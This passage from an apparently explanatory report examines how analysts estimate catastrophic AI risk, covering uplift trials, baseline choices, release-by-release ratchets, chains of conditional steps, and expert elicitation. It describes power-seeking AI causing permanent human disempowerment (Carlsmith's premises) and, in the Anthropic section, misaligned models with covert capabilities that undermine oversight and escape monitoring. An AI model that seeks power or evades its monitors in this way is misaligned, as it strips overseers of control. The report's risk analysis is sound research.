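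| Mythos Preview | Earlier model, Opus 4.6 | Critical failures per protocol | 4.3 with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 |
| Reflection AI | Rival model, Kimi K3 | Average plan score | 0.4 with Beam, 6.6 with Kimi K3 |

Uplift shrinks when the control group has better tools. Opus 4 had an uplift ratio of 2.53 over the control group, and Sonnet 4 had a ratio of 1.70. If both ratios used the same control group, Opus 4 users did only about 1.5 times as well as Sonnet 4 users. Tools other than AI can also reduce uplift. On one of the eight problem sets, Zhang and colleagues gave participants the key research paper, and the AI group lost its advantage, scoring 53.4% against the internet-only group's 58.2%.

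Reflection AI's trial had no group without AI, so it could not measure uplift over the internet. Even so, the company concluded that neither model materially helped novices. The low scores partly support this. If nobody can score below zero, Beam's average uplift in this sample was at most 0.4 points. But averages are a poor guide to unusually able users. Eight of the ten people using Kimi K3 scored zero, while one scored 56, about 85% of the group's combined score. A sample of ten may easily include no such people, but an upper limit on catastrophic risk has to account for them.

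Measured uplift depends on the skill of the people used as the baseline. On a virology test in the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts scored 22.2%. Novices with AI therefore scored more than five times as high as novices without it, but only 1.25 times as high as experts. Experts may also benefit from AI in ways that novices cannot. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise wrong answers or know what to ask next, and AI models in their trial often gave incorrect information on one of the hardest tasks.

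A trial on novices shows whether AI adds to the number of capable attackers, but not how much it helps people who are already capable. This matters for Righetti's model, in which PhDs account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk by his central values. Righetti wrote in a post for METR (2026) that trials with teams of experts would be substantially harder to run. Anthropic's June judgement about Mythos 5 and well-resourced groups covers a newer model and more capable users than the mid-2025 laboratory trial.

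Hong and colleagues obtained different ratios from the same participants depending on which outcome they measured. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's for completing all the core tasks, but 1.25 times for one of those tasks alone. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. An analyst who looked only at completion would miss this progress, but relying only on the steps might lead them to overstate how often people finish.

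The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes from these trials that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. An attack needs both, so an uplift ratio measured on only one of them does not describe uplift for the whole attack.

Suppose that an analyst in the running example did not know the 0.6% success rate and instead multiplied the 0.1% baseline by a trial result:

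| Ratio used | Success per attempt | Marginal risk after safeguards | Below the 0.1% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.42 (laboratory tasks, pooled) | 0.142% | 0.017% | Yes |
| 3.4 (accuracy on computer tasks) | 0.34% | 0.096% | Yes |
| 4.16 (odds on computer tasks) | 0.416% | 0.126% | No |

The last two rows come from the same trial, and whether the developer passes depends on the choice between accuracy and odds. None of these ratios is a sound substitute for the chance that an attack succeeds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to only double if a laboratory trial found fivefold uplift. In Righetti's model, STEM graduates' laboratory success rises elevenfold, while the probability of an epidemic rises sevenfold.

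Results for people using AI also go out of date quickly. Four new frontier models launched while the laboratory trial was running, according to Righetti's METR post. The result for the internet group should last longer. Experts had disagreed about how much novices could do without AI, and later trials can now compare new models with a measured baseline.

A rise of ten percentage points would multiply Righetti's 1% baseline by 11, but the trial's 6.6% baseline by only 2.5. The two baselines are not directly comparable, because Righetti's allows for people who give up early, while the trial paid participants to attend and gave them a fully equipped laboratory. An analyst who applies an uplift figure from a trial to a risk model has to decide whether to carry over the percentage-point increase or the ratio.

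### The release-by-release ratchet

If each new model's baseline is the model before it, a developer can exceed a limit through a series of releases that each comply with it. Suppose the developer in the running example reaches a success rate of 0.6% per attempt through five releases instead of one. Each release replaces the one before, so we don't need to add up the risk from models in service at the same time. Each raises the success rate by 0.1 percentage points, so its marginal risk is 2 × 0.1% × 20% = 0.04%.

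| Release | Success per attempt | Marginal risk against the predecessor | Marginal risk against no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 0.04% | 0.08% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.04% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 0.04% | 0.16% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 0.04% | 0.20% |

Each release is well under the 0.1% limit when the analyst compares it with its predecessor. If the baseline is instead no AI, the third release exceeds the limit and the fifth reaches twice the limit. Had the developer made the same total improvement in a single release, that release would have scored 0.2% and failed.

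If the baseline is the previous model, any release that adds less than 0.25 points of success passes, however many releases came before it. The limit then restricts the risk each release can add, but not the total the developer can add. It also rewards frequent, small releases, which companies may already prefer for commercial reasons.

Small steps are also hard to detect. The laboratory trial had 153 participants and was still unlikely to detect a doubling of the odds of success. A step from 0.5% to 0.6% is an increase of only a fifth. An analyst who treats "no significant difference" as no difference will assign each release zero instead of 0.04%, even though the five together raise the success rate sixfold.

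A competitor baseline can produce the same ratchet across an industry. When one company releases a slightly more capable model, that model becomes part of its rivals' baseline, and they can then release one that is slightly more capable still. The next open-weight developer, for example, can now count Beam as already available.

A developer can avoid the ratchet by keeping one baseline for all its releases and reporting any other comparison alongside it. Anthropic's August Risk Report covers both the absolute risk and the marginal risk given other developers, an approach that Mowshowitz welcomed. A reviewer can look up the baseline in the developer's earlier estimates and recalculate the new estimate against it. If the developer has switched its baseline from no AI to competitors' models since its last estimate, the reviewer should ask whether the new release would have passed under the old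 baseline.

However, a fixed baseline can rule out a release even when blocking it would not reduce risk. A sixth release exactly as dangerous as the fifth would score 0.2% against no AI and fail, but blocking it would not make anyone safer while the fifth was still available. To meet the limit, the developer would have to strengthen the safeguards on the fifth release or withdraw it.

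## Breaking a catastrophe into conditional steps

Whichever baseline they choose, analysts need to estimate how likely an attempt is to succeed, both with the AI system and without it. They do this by dividing the scenario into conditional steps, which are events that each have a probability given that the earlier events have happened. A group planning a biological attack, for example, might have to obtain a pathogen, grow it, prepare it for use, avoid arrest and release it.

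### Combining the steps

If an attack needs every step, its probability follows from the product rule:

**P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁)**

The vertical bar means "given". The rule is exact even if the steps are not independent, but each probability has to take the earlier steps into account. The second factor in the example is the chance of growing the pathogen among groups that have already obtained it, which may be much higher than the chance among all groups that want to grow it.

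Sometimes an attacker has several routes and needs only one to work. The probability of success is then one minus the probability that every route fails. For independent routes, this is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…, so two routes with a 20% chance each give a 36% chance of success. If the routes tend to fail together, the probability is lower.

In the running example, an attempt with the developer's models has a 0.6% chance of success. Five steps with a 36% chance of success each would produce that figure, because 0.36⁵ is about 0.6%.

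Multiplying the probabilities of the steps also compounds uplift. AI could raise the overall chance of success over five steps sixfold, from 0.1% to 0.6%, by multiplying the chance at each step by only about 1.43. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found a pooled ratio of 1.42, which would compound to 5.8 if it applied to each of five steps. But the 95% range around that ratio would compound to a range from 0.2 to more than 120.

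### Adding steps and leaving out routes

Splitting a step into smaller ones tends to lower the overall estimate, although it should make no difference, since one 36% step is equivalent to two 60% steps. The estimate falls because people are reluctant to give probabilities close to 100%. Ten steps that are each 99% likely have about a 90% chance of all happening, but an expert who cautiously calls each of them 90% likely will arrive at about 35%.

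Adding a new requirement does change the result. Suppose that an analyst in the running example adds a sixth step, judged 80% likely, to attempts both with and without AI. The estimate falls from 0.2% to 0.16%. Further steps of the same kind would eventually bring it under the limit:

| Extra steps at 80% | Success with the models | Success without AI | Marginal risk after safeguards | Below the 0.1% limit? |
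|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60% | 0.10% | 0.20% | No |
| 1 | 0.48% | 0.08% | 0.16% | No |
| 3 | 0.31% | 0.05% | 0.102% | No |
| 4 | 0.25% | 0.04% | 0.082% | Yes |

A step belongs in the model only if the attack cannot succeed without it and no other step already covers it. If the probability of growing a pathogen is based on how often past groups succeeded, and some of those groups failed because the police arrested them, a separate step for avoiding arrest would count those failures twice.

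SaferAI has rules to prevent this. It takes the steps of its cyberattack models from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do, and includes a step only if failing at it would end the attack. It drops steps whose success is already counted in another step, and does not split steps that nearly always succeed. A reviewer can apply the same test by deleting each step and checking whether the attack could still work. The reviewer should also check that the baseline has the same steps. Applying the four extra steps only to attempts with AI would lower the estimate to 0.058%.

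Overlooking a route to success also lowers an estimate. Suppose one of the 36% steps in the running example can be completed by either of two independent routes, each with a 20% chance of success, and the analyst knows about only one. The estimated chance of overall success falls from 0.6% to 0.34%. If the missing route is available only with AI, the baseline stays at 0.1%, so the estimated marginal risk after safeguards is 0.094% and the developer passes.

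Analysts tend to make this error because they usually build a chain by imagining one way an attack could go, but attackers can change their plans when something fails. A reviewer can ask, for each step, what a determined attacker would do after failing at it.

### Average probabilities and conditional ones

The 36% figures in the running example could be averages over attackers of very different ability. Suppose that half of them succeed at each step with a probability of 60% and the other half with a probability of 12%:

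| Attackers | Chance at each step | Chance of completing all five |
|---|---|---|
| More able half | 60% | 7.8% |
| Less able half | 12% | 0.002% |
| All attackers | 36% on average | 3.9% |

Multiplying the averages gives 0.6%, but the true chance is 3.9%. Most attackers who get past the first step belong to the more able half, so the remaining group is more likely to succeed at the next one. The correct conditional probabilities are 36%, 52%, 58%, 60% and 60%, which multiply to 3.9%.

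If the baseline remained at 0.1%, the marginal risk after safeguards would be about 1.5% instead of 0.2%. The developer would exceed the limit by a factor of 15, even though the average for each step is unchanged.

Money, patience and access to equipment can have the same effect as ability, since each helps at several steps. AI can too, if a model that is good at planning one stage of an attack is also good at planning the others. Dependence between steps can also lower the risk. For instance, a group that buys more equipment may be more likely to finish its laboratory work but also more likely to attract attention.

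Analysts can easily use average probabilities by accident where they need conditional ones. If they take each step's probability from a different test or ask about each step separately, nothing in the procedure makes the later probabilities conditional on success at the earlier steps. One warning sign is that success at the early steps never makes the later ones more likely.

### Carlsmith's six premises

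The best-known estimate of this kind concerns loss of control. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published a report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, that divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand their strategic position | 65% | 65% |
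| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that do not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than superficially attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

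Carlsmith later raised the total from about 5% to more than 10%. Modest increases in several of the estimates can double such a product. For example, raising both 65% estimates to 75%, both 40% estimates to 46%, and the 80% estimate to 92% would be enough.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turned Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model and included the answers of researchers who had reviewed his report. The median reviewer's answers implied a risk of 9.15%, but the estimates varied widely. In a distribution fitted to the answers, about one expert in ten put the risk above 17%, and about one in twenty above 27%. Some results were missing because reviewers were reluctant to accept how Carlsmith divided up the problem.

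Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, had already named a general objection to such arguments, the "multiple-stage fallacy". He argued that anyone can make an outcome seem unlikely by listing enough stages on the way to it. In his view, people do not raise the later probabilities enough to account for the earlier stages having occurred, they avoid probabilities close to 100%, and they forget other routes to the same outcome.

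Yudkowsky's example was an analysis from August 2015 by the statistician Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages. Silver gave Trump about a 50% chance at each stage, and so a 2% chance overall. Trump won, which alone does not refute a 2% forecast, but the stages were clearly related, since a candidate who has survived five probably has strengths that will help with the sixth.

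Nate Soares reversed Carlsmith's framing by treating catastrophe as the default and asking what would have to go right to avoid it. If safety required five things that were each 80% likely, the chance of safety would be 33% and the chance of catastrophe 67%. Someone with consistent probabilities would get the same answer from both framings, so a large gap between the two answers would suggest that their probabilities were inconsistent.

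A defender of Carlsmith's method can reply that the product rule is correct, and that these objections concern the numbers people put into it, which an analyst can correct. Judging the outcome as a whole is itself prone to the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate a detailed story as more probable than one of its parts. Some sceptics of AI risk also think arguments like Carlsmith's are too readily believed. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a common complaint that they are "a bit abstract and a bit conjunctive", and that arguments of this type are often wrong in unexpected ways.

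Some evidence suggests that the fallacy is avoidable. In 2022 a health economist asked 42 readers of online AI-risk forums for a probability at each of Carlsmith's steps and for the overall risk. The products of the step probabilities roughly matched the overall estimates. This may only mean that respondents adjusted one set of answers to fit the other, but the steps did not push the total down. The step-by-step answers also showed where people disagreed. The 14 self-described experts put the chance that humanity would fail to contain a misbehaving AI at about three in four, while the others put it at about one in two. This accounted for nearly all of the difference between the two groups' totals.

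### Single values and wide uncertainty

The economist mainly argued that multiplying one best guess for each step hides how uneven the possibilities are. To test this, he used a method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the apparent absence of alien civilisations. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers and repeated this 5,000 times.

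About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in 20 were 50% or more. Low answers affect the product more than high ones. For example, four steps at 60% and a fifth at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and even a sixth step at 100% cannot raise that figure.

The economist's headline figure was 1.6%, compared with 18.7% from multiplying single estimates. The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, an average strongly influenced by very low results. The ordinary average of the same simulations was about 9.6%.

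The arithmetic mean of the risk estimates is the appropriate figure to compare with a limit on the probability of catastrophe. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the yearly risk is 1% and a 90% chance that it is negligible. The probability of catastrophe this year is then about 0.1%, but the median estimate is close to zero.

The simulation also assumed that a person's answer at one step has no connection with their answers at the others. In reality, someone who is pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about the rest. After a reader raised this problem, the economist recalculated the results with each respondent's answers kept together:

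| Method | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers drawn from different respondents | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Missing answers may explain part of the difference. The economist did not think a factor of about two undermined the conclusion, because the uncertainty spanned orders of magnitude. But a factor of two would matter a great deal to the developer in the running example, whose estimate exceeds the limit by about that much.

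The effect can be much larger when opinions are far apart. Suppose one expert gives each of six steps a 10% chance and another gives each 99%. Their overall probabilities are one in a million and 94%, which average to 47%. If a simulation mixes their answers step by step, the average falls to 2.6%. Mixing assumes that each expert may be right about some steps and wrong about others, whereas keeping each expert's answers together assumes that one of them has the better overall picture. The analyst has to choose between these assumptions before combining the experts' answers.

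Multiplying the average values for each step therefore gives the correct average risk if the uncertainties at each step are independent. If the values rise and fall together, the product is too low, for the same reason as in the example with more and less able attackers. A reviewer should check which inputs the simulation drew independently, and whether one unknown, such as how capable the next model will be, affects several of them.

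### When the order of events matters

In a simple chain, each step either happens or does not. The economist's second essay examined what this leaves out. Carlsmith's chain gives the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, but does not account for people finding a way to make AI safe first, or for another disaster happening before AI can cause one.

The economist kept the steps but added dates from the survey. The outcome of each simulation depended on which came first: a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI, a solution to the alignment problem, or an unrelated catastrophe. The estimated risk from uncontrolled AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

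About 20% of the survey's respondents expected alignment to be solved before an AI catastrophe, but a model that used only median dates would miss this possibility. The median date was between 2054 and 2057 for a catastrophe and 2060 for solving alignment, so in such a model the solution would always arrive slightly too late. Moving the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 also reduced the risk, by roughly half.

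The figure is lower partly because other disasters, such as nuclear war, could happen before AI causes one. That reduces the risk from AI without making people safer. The model also treated alignment as a single discovery that removes the danger completely, an assumption the economist thought was probably unrealistic.

Timing can matter in misuse scenarios too. If a group has to finish before the police find it, a model that halves the time required will raise the chance of success, even if the group would eventually have managed every step unaided. An analyst who asks only whether people can complete each task will miss this kind of uplift.

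### Anthropic's breakdown of misalignment risk

The August Risk Report by Anthropic uses a similar structure with words in place of numbers. It defines misalignment risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations that safeguards have not prevented. The company first sets aside misalignment that someone deliberately engineers and harm outside its eight pathways, whose completeness is a separate question. It divides what remains into three types and breaks each one down in the same way:

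**risk = probability of occurrence × expected harm if it occurs × share of harm left unmitigated**

Misalignment is "known" if Anthropic has reason to believe it exists. "Pervasive" misalignment appears across a wide range of inputs, so training and testing would probably reveal it. "Context-dependent" misalignment appears only under narrower conditions.

| Type of misalignment | Occurrence | Harm if it occurs | Mitigation |
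|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Already observed | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely | Not rated | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Rated together with harm | Expected harm is low | Likely |

Mowshowitz accepts this breakdown as an accounting identity, true by definition, but doubts that it is useful when nobody can measure the terms. In the middle row, for example, readers could not calculate the expected harm without a value for the missing term, even if they agreed on what "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely" meant.

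The factors also depend on one another. Much of the argument rests on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Mowshowitz disputes the "somewhat likely" rating for a related reason. Pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about would already have escaped Anthropic's checks, so Anthropic's safeguards would be less likely to stop the harm.

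The effect can be shown with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has strong covert capabilities:

| | Chance of unknown pervasive misalignment | Share of harm left unmitigated |
|---|---|---|
| With strong covert capabilities | 10% | 90% |
| Without them | 1% | 20% |
| Average | 1.9% | 27% |

Multiplying the average probability of misalignment by the average share left unmitigated gives 0.5%. The correct figure is 1.1%, because misalignment is most likely in the cases where safeguards are weakest. When misalignment occurs, the share left unmitigated is 57%, about twice the overall average.

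A long chain can also weaken an argument for safety. Anthropic's case that it would catch many kinds of harmful behaviour in internal use has four steps: a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, some would occur where Anthropic monitors activity, the monitors would detect at least one, and staff would then prevent the harm. If each step is 80% likely given the earlier ones, the chance that all four hold is 41%. Each step would have to be about 95% likely for the conclusion to be 81% likely.

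Verbal ratings can still be checked for consistency when risks are added. Anthropic argued that its claims supported a "very low" rating for the eight pathways, but it rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment "low". Mowshowitz points out that the total therefore cannot be "very low".

For their external METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their work as relatively lightweight. Reviewers working only from a report can check whether its claims support one another, but they can do little to test the evidence behind each factor.

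### Asking about the steps or the outcome

SaferAI asks experts narrow questions. A typical one is how likely a certain type of attacker is to complete a certain step of an attack on a certain target, using an AI model that can solve cybersecurity test problems up to a given difficulty. It then combines the answers in a model to estimate yearly damage.

When SaferAI presented this method online, a critic suggested it would be more accurate to give the experts a full description of an AI model and ask them directly how much damage it would cause in a year. Experts could then allow for effects that SaferAI's risk model left out, such as attacks multiplying once they became profitable, or defenders spending more on security once their losses grew. The critic thought step-by-step modelling contributed more in nuclear safety than it could in cybersecurity.

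SaferAI replied that its experts had found narrow questions easier to reason about and easier to agree on. It also cited a textbook on expert judgement that refers to three studies from 1988 to 1996 supporting detailed questions. SaferAI conceded that these findings were old and might not apply to its models, and that errors in combining the answers could cancel out the benefit. Its model treats the inputs as independent. Modelling the links between them would require experts to estimate more quantities, and poor estimates could make the result worse.

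The critic objected that experts who agree on every narrow question but disagree about the total must disagree about how the answers fit together, and that the method hides this disagreement inside a model the organisers chose.

This is a serious objection to treating the product as the experts' own view of the risk. But a direct estimate gives a reviewer little to examine, and SaferAI was concerned that experts answering a broad question would each imagine a different scenario. A model with steps also identifies where attackers are most likely to fail. In SaferAI's scenario of ransomware against small companies, attackers without AI had more trouble gaining higher access rights on a computer than moving between computers. For attackers with the best AI of late 2025, moving between computers was harder, which is useful to know when deciding where to spend a security budget.

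Analysts can ask both kinds of question if they collect the direct estimates before showing the experts the product. Suppose experts in the running example put the developer's marginal risk at 1% a year when asked directly, but their answers about the steps lead to 0.2%. The analyst could then ask them to explain the gap. They might name a route the model lacks, or say they were picturing a well-funded group that would do well at every step. If they cannot explain the gap, the analyst should report both figures, because both exceed the 0.1% limit and the choice between them determines how much the developer has to change.

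## Choosing the experts and combining their answers

The answers depend on whom analysts ask, whether the questions are about the steps or the outcome. Analysts have records of how often criminals demand ransoms, but none of how many groups will attempt a catastrophe next year with a newly released AI model. For quantities without such records, they use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities or quantities from experts.

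Relying on a single expert or team is risky. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 estimates of existential hazards. In one case, two teams used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from influenza research, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. The reviewers found no method best for every purpose, but they recommended wider use of structured elicitation, including the Delphi technique. In Delphi, experts answer separately, learn what the others think and then revise their answers.

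### How an elicitation runs

SaferAI uses a version of Delphi called IDEA, which stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. Each stage leaves some decisions to the analyst:

| Stage | What happens | What the analyst decides |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Each expert answers alone | Whom to invite, what to tell them, how to word the questions |
| Discuss | The experts compare answers and reasons | Who leads the discussion and which disagreements it covers |
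| Estimate | Each expert revises alone | How many rounds to hold |
| Aggregate | The analyst pools the final answers | Which pooling rule to use and whether some experts count for more |

Answering alone at first keeps a senior or talkative expert from setting everyone's starting point. Revising alone lets people change their minds without backing down in front of colleagues.

For each quantity, the experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest values they find plausible, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. Murray and colleagues explain that this four-part question is meant to reduce overconfidence. SaferAI also gives the experts simple calibration exercises, because subject experts may have little practice expressing their knowledge as probabilities.

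### Who takes part

Few people understand both AI and the harm in question, so a panel needs to combine different kinds of expertise. For biological risk, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends including biosecurity experts, who can judge what a test score means in practice; biological-weapons experts, who can judge whether a threat is realistic; and biodefence practitioners, who know how well the barriers to an attack work.

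The analyst does not fully control who takes part. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for its study, and nine accepted. The other 34 may have had different views. For example, working network defenders may have been too busy, and people who think AI makes little difference may not have found the study worth their time.

One expert's refusal to take part can decide whether the developer passes. Suppose the figure of 2 attempts per year in the running example is the mean of five experts' answers: 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 2 and 6.4. This gives the original estimate of 0.20%. If the expert who answered 6.4 had declined, the mean would have been 0.9, and the developer would have passed with an estimate of 0.09%. If the expert who answered 0.2 had declined instead, the estimate would have been 0.245%.

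A reviewer can ask for lists of the people invited and the people who took part, and for any reasons people gave for declining. It would be a bad sign if the analyst had kept inviting people after seeing the first answers.

### What the experts are told and asked

SaferAI gives its experts past rates of attack, incident reports and similar cases. Without this information, the experts might picture different situations, but it can also anchor them to the first number they see. To test for anchoring, Murray and colleagues sent a reviewer of one baseline model 12 probabilities, including three they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer in a field with plenty of records, and a false number about biological attacks would be harder to spot.

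SaferAI describes each hypothetical AI model by the hardest test problem it can reliably solve, so the choice of test may affect the estimates. In its study, estimates rose more steeply with task difficulty on BountyBench, a set of real software vulnerabilities, than on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. This may be because BountyBench is more relevant to real attacks, or because the tasks chosen from it covered a wider range of difficulty.

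Even "best guess" is ambiguous. People asked for one tend to give the value they find most likely, which is lower than the average when the uncertainty is mostly on the high side. For unbounded quantities, SaferAI fits a curve, the PERT distribution, in which

**mean = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6**

Suppose an expert in the running example thinks 0.9 attempts per year is most likely and is certain the number is between 0.1 and 8.3. The mean is (0.1 + 4 × 0.9 + 8.3) / 6 = 2. Using the mean instead of the expert's best guess would raise the reported risk from 0.09% to 0.20%.

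### SaferAI's ransomware panel

The nine experts worked on one of SaferAI's nine cyberattack scenarios, ransomware against small companies. The model had ten quantities to estimate at five levels of AI capability, so a full set was 50 estimates per expert, each with a range and a written reason. To reduce the work, SaferAI did not ask about steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI. Between the two rounds, superforecasters led an online workshop on the main disagreements. The process can take up to a month of part-time work for one scenario.

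The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues point out that this may partly be because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit.

Some answers suggested that experts had not used all the information they had. One expert's value with AI was a third of the baseline value, and another expert gave the same answer for all five levels of capability. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, as they might if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation between this distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38.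 These correlations do not show who was right, because the whole group could be wrong.

SaferAI's simulation combines the answers by repeatedly picking one expert at random, with equal chances, and drawing every value from that person's ranges. Keeping each expert's answers together avoids the artificial mixing of optimists and pessimists described in the previous section. The resulting distribution had such a long upper tail that its mean was above the middle half of the results. A developer allowed to report the median could therefore have reported a much lower figure from the same nine experts.

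### Simulated experts

SaferAI's other eight scenarios would have needed thousands more estimates, so the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play the experts. They wrote five expert profiles with different backgrounds, such as the leader of a team that tests companies' defences by attacking them. The model gave one set of estimates in each role, and the researchers took the mean of the five sets. They ran only one round because a second had not noticeably improved the estimates in early trials.

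For the ransomware scenario, they could compare the two panels:

| | Human experts | Simulated experts |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | 9 people, two rounds | 5 profiles, one round |
| Probabilities | Used as the reference | Within 6% on average, never more than 15% away |
| Quantities | Wide disagreement | Often lower, by up to 70% |
| Increase in total risk due to AI | Larger | Smaller, in places by more than a factor of ten |
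| Effect of greater AI capability | Total risk always rises | Total risk sometimes falls |

The tenfold gap is not surprising, because the model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes and the damage per success. If a panel's figures for two of these three quantities are 70% lower, the product is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the original, or about 11 times lower, even if the panels agree closely on the probabilities. In the running example, a 70% lower figure for attempts would by itself reduce the estimate to 0.06%.

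Nobody knows which panel was closer to the truth. In an earlier comparison, the simulated experts agreed closely with one of two groups of human experts, and SaferAI describes the simulated answers as consistent with those of more conservative humans. Using simulated experts may therefore be like inviting only the people who expect AI to help attackers least.

They also tended to give narrow, symmetrical ranges, even where the baseline range was wide and skewed. This can lower the mean without changing the most likely value. If the expert who thought 0.9 attempts most likely had given a range from 0.5 to 1.5 instead of 0.1 to 8.3, the mean would have been 0.93 instead of 2. SaferAI thinks this partly explains why its models showed AI reducing the risk in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. Those two results are therefore weak evidence that AI did not help the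 attackers.

With a simulated panel, an analyst can also choose which run to report, a choice that hardly exists with human experts. Repeating a human study takes months and the experts may refuse, but an analyst can rerun a simulated one in an afternoon with new profiles, a reworded prompt or a different language model. Each version is defensible. For example, SaferAI used five detailed profiles, while an earlier study used 50 brief ones. If a single run has a 20% chance of producing an estimate below the limit, ten independent runs have an 89% chance of producing at least one such estimate. A reader who sees only that run cannot tell that it was one of ten.

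Analysts can prevent this by fixing the profiles, prompts, language model and number of runs in advance, then publishing every run. A reviewer can also repeat the exercise, which is an advantage over a human panel. As a further precaution, analysts can use a language model from a company other than the one whose risk they are estimating.

### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers from biosecurity think tanks, and 59% of them said they had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work.

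The participants then answered again for 13 hypothetical advances in AI, and for some of these with safeguards in place. The median expert gave these answers:

| Assumption | Yearly probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

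The superforecasters' results were similar. One safeguard was protecting models whose weights stay private against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. The other was requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The 0.4% reflects what the experts believed these measures would achieve, not a test of them.

The institute says that safeguards would nearly cancel the increase. That fairly describes a fall from 1.25% to 0.4%, but the remaining rise of 0.1 percentage points would still use up all of a 0.1% limit. The 0.3% that the institute calls a baseline is the median expert's forecast for 2028, including whatever AI they thought likely by then, and not the risk in a world without AI. Subtracting it from 1.5% therefore gives the effect of one advance, not the total effect of AI. Even that is approximate, because the difference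 between two medians need not equal the median expert's own difference.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. When the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers then put the risk nearer to 1.5% than 0.3%. But when the institute later surveyed 77 people about a similar outcome, the median was again 0.3%. The later survey used different participants and a definition that also included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. Still, experts' estimates of the risk if a model passed a test may be a poor guide to their estimates once one has. Someone who expects a model to pass in 2032 probably imagines one that is also much better than o3 at everything else.

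The later survey also asked for predictions of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues before the results were known:

| Group | Novices completing the core tasks, internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (77), including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the furthest off, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner. The groups were small and none of the differences between them was statistically significant, although the same ranking appeared in more than three-quarters of the institute's resampling checks. Across the two studies, forecasters underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test and overestimated how much it would help in the laboratory. An analyst therefore cannot correct for both errors by shifting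 every expert answer in the same direction.

When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The answers also became much less spread out. In the first survey, a quarter had been at or below 0.005% and a quarter at or above 1%. The forecasters had also seen one another's answers, so some may have moved closer to the group without learning anything about the risk.

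### Domain experts and superforecasters

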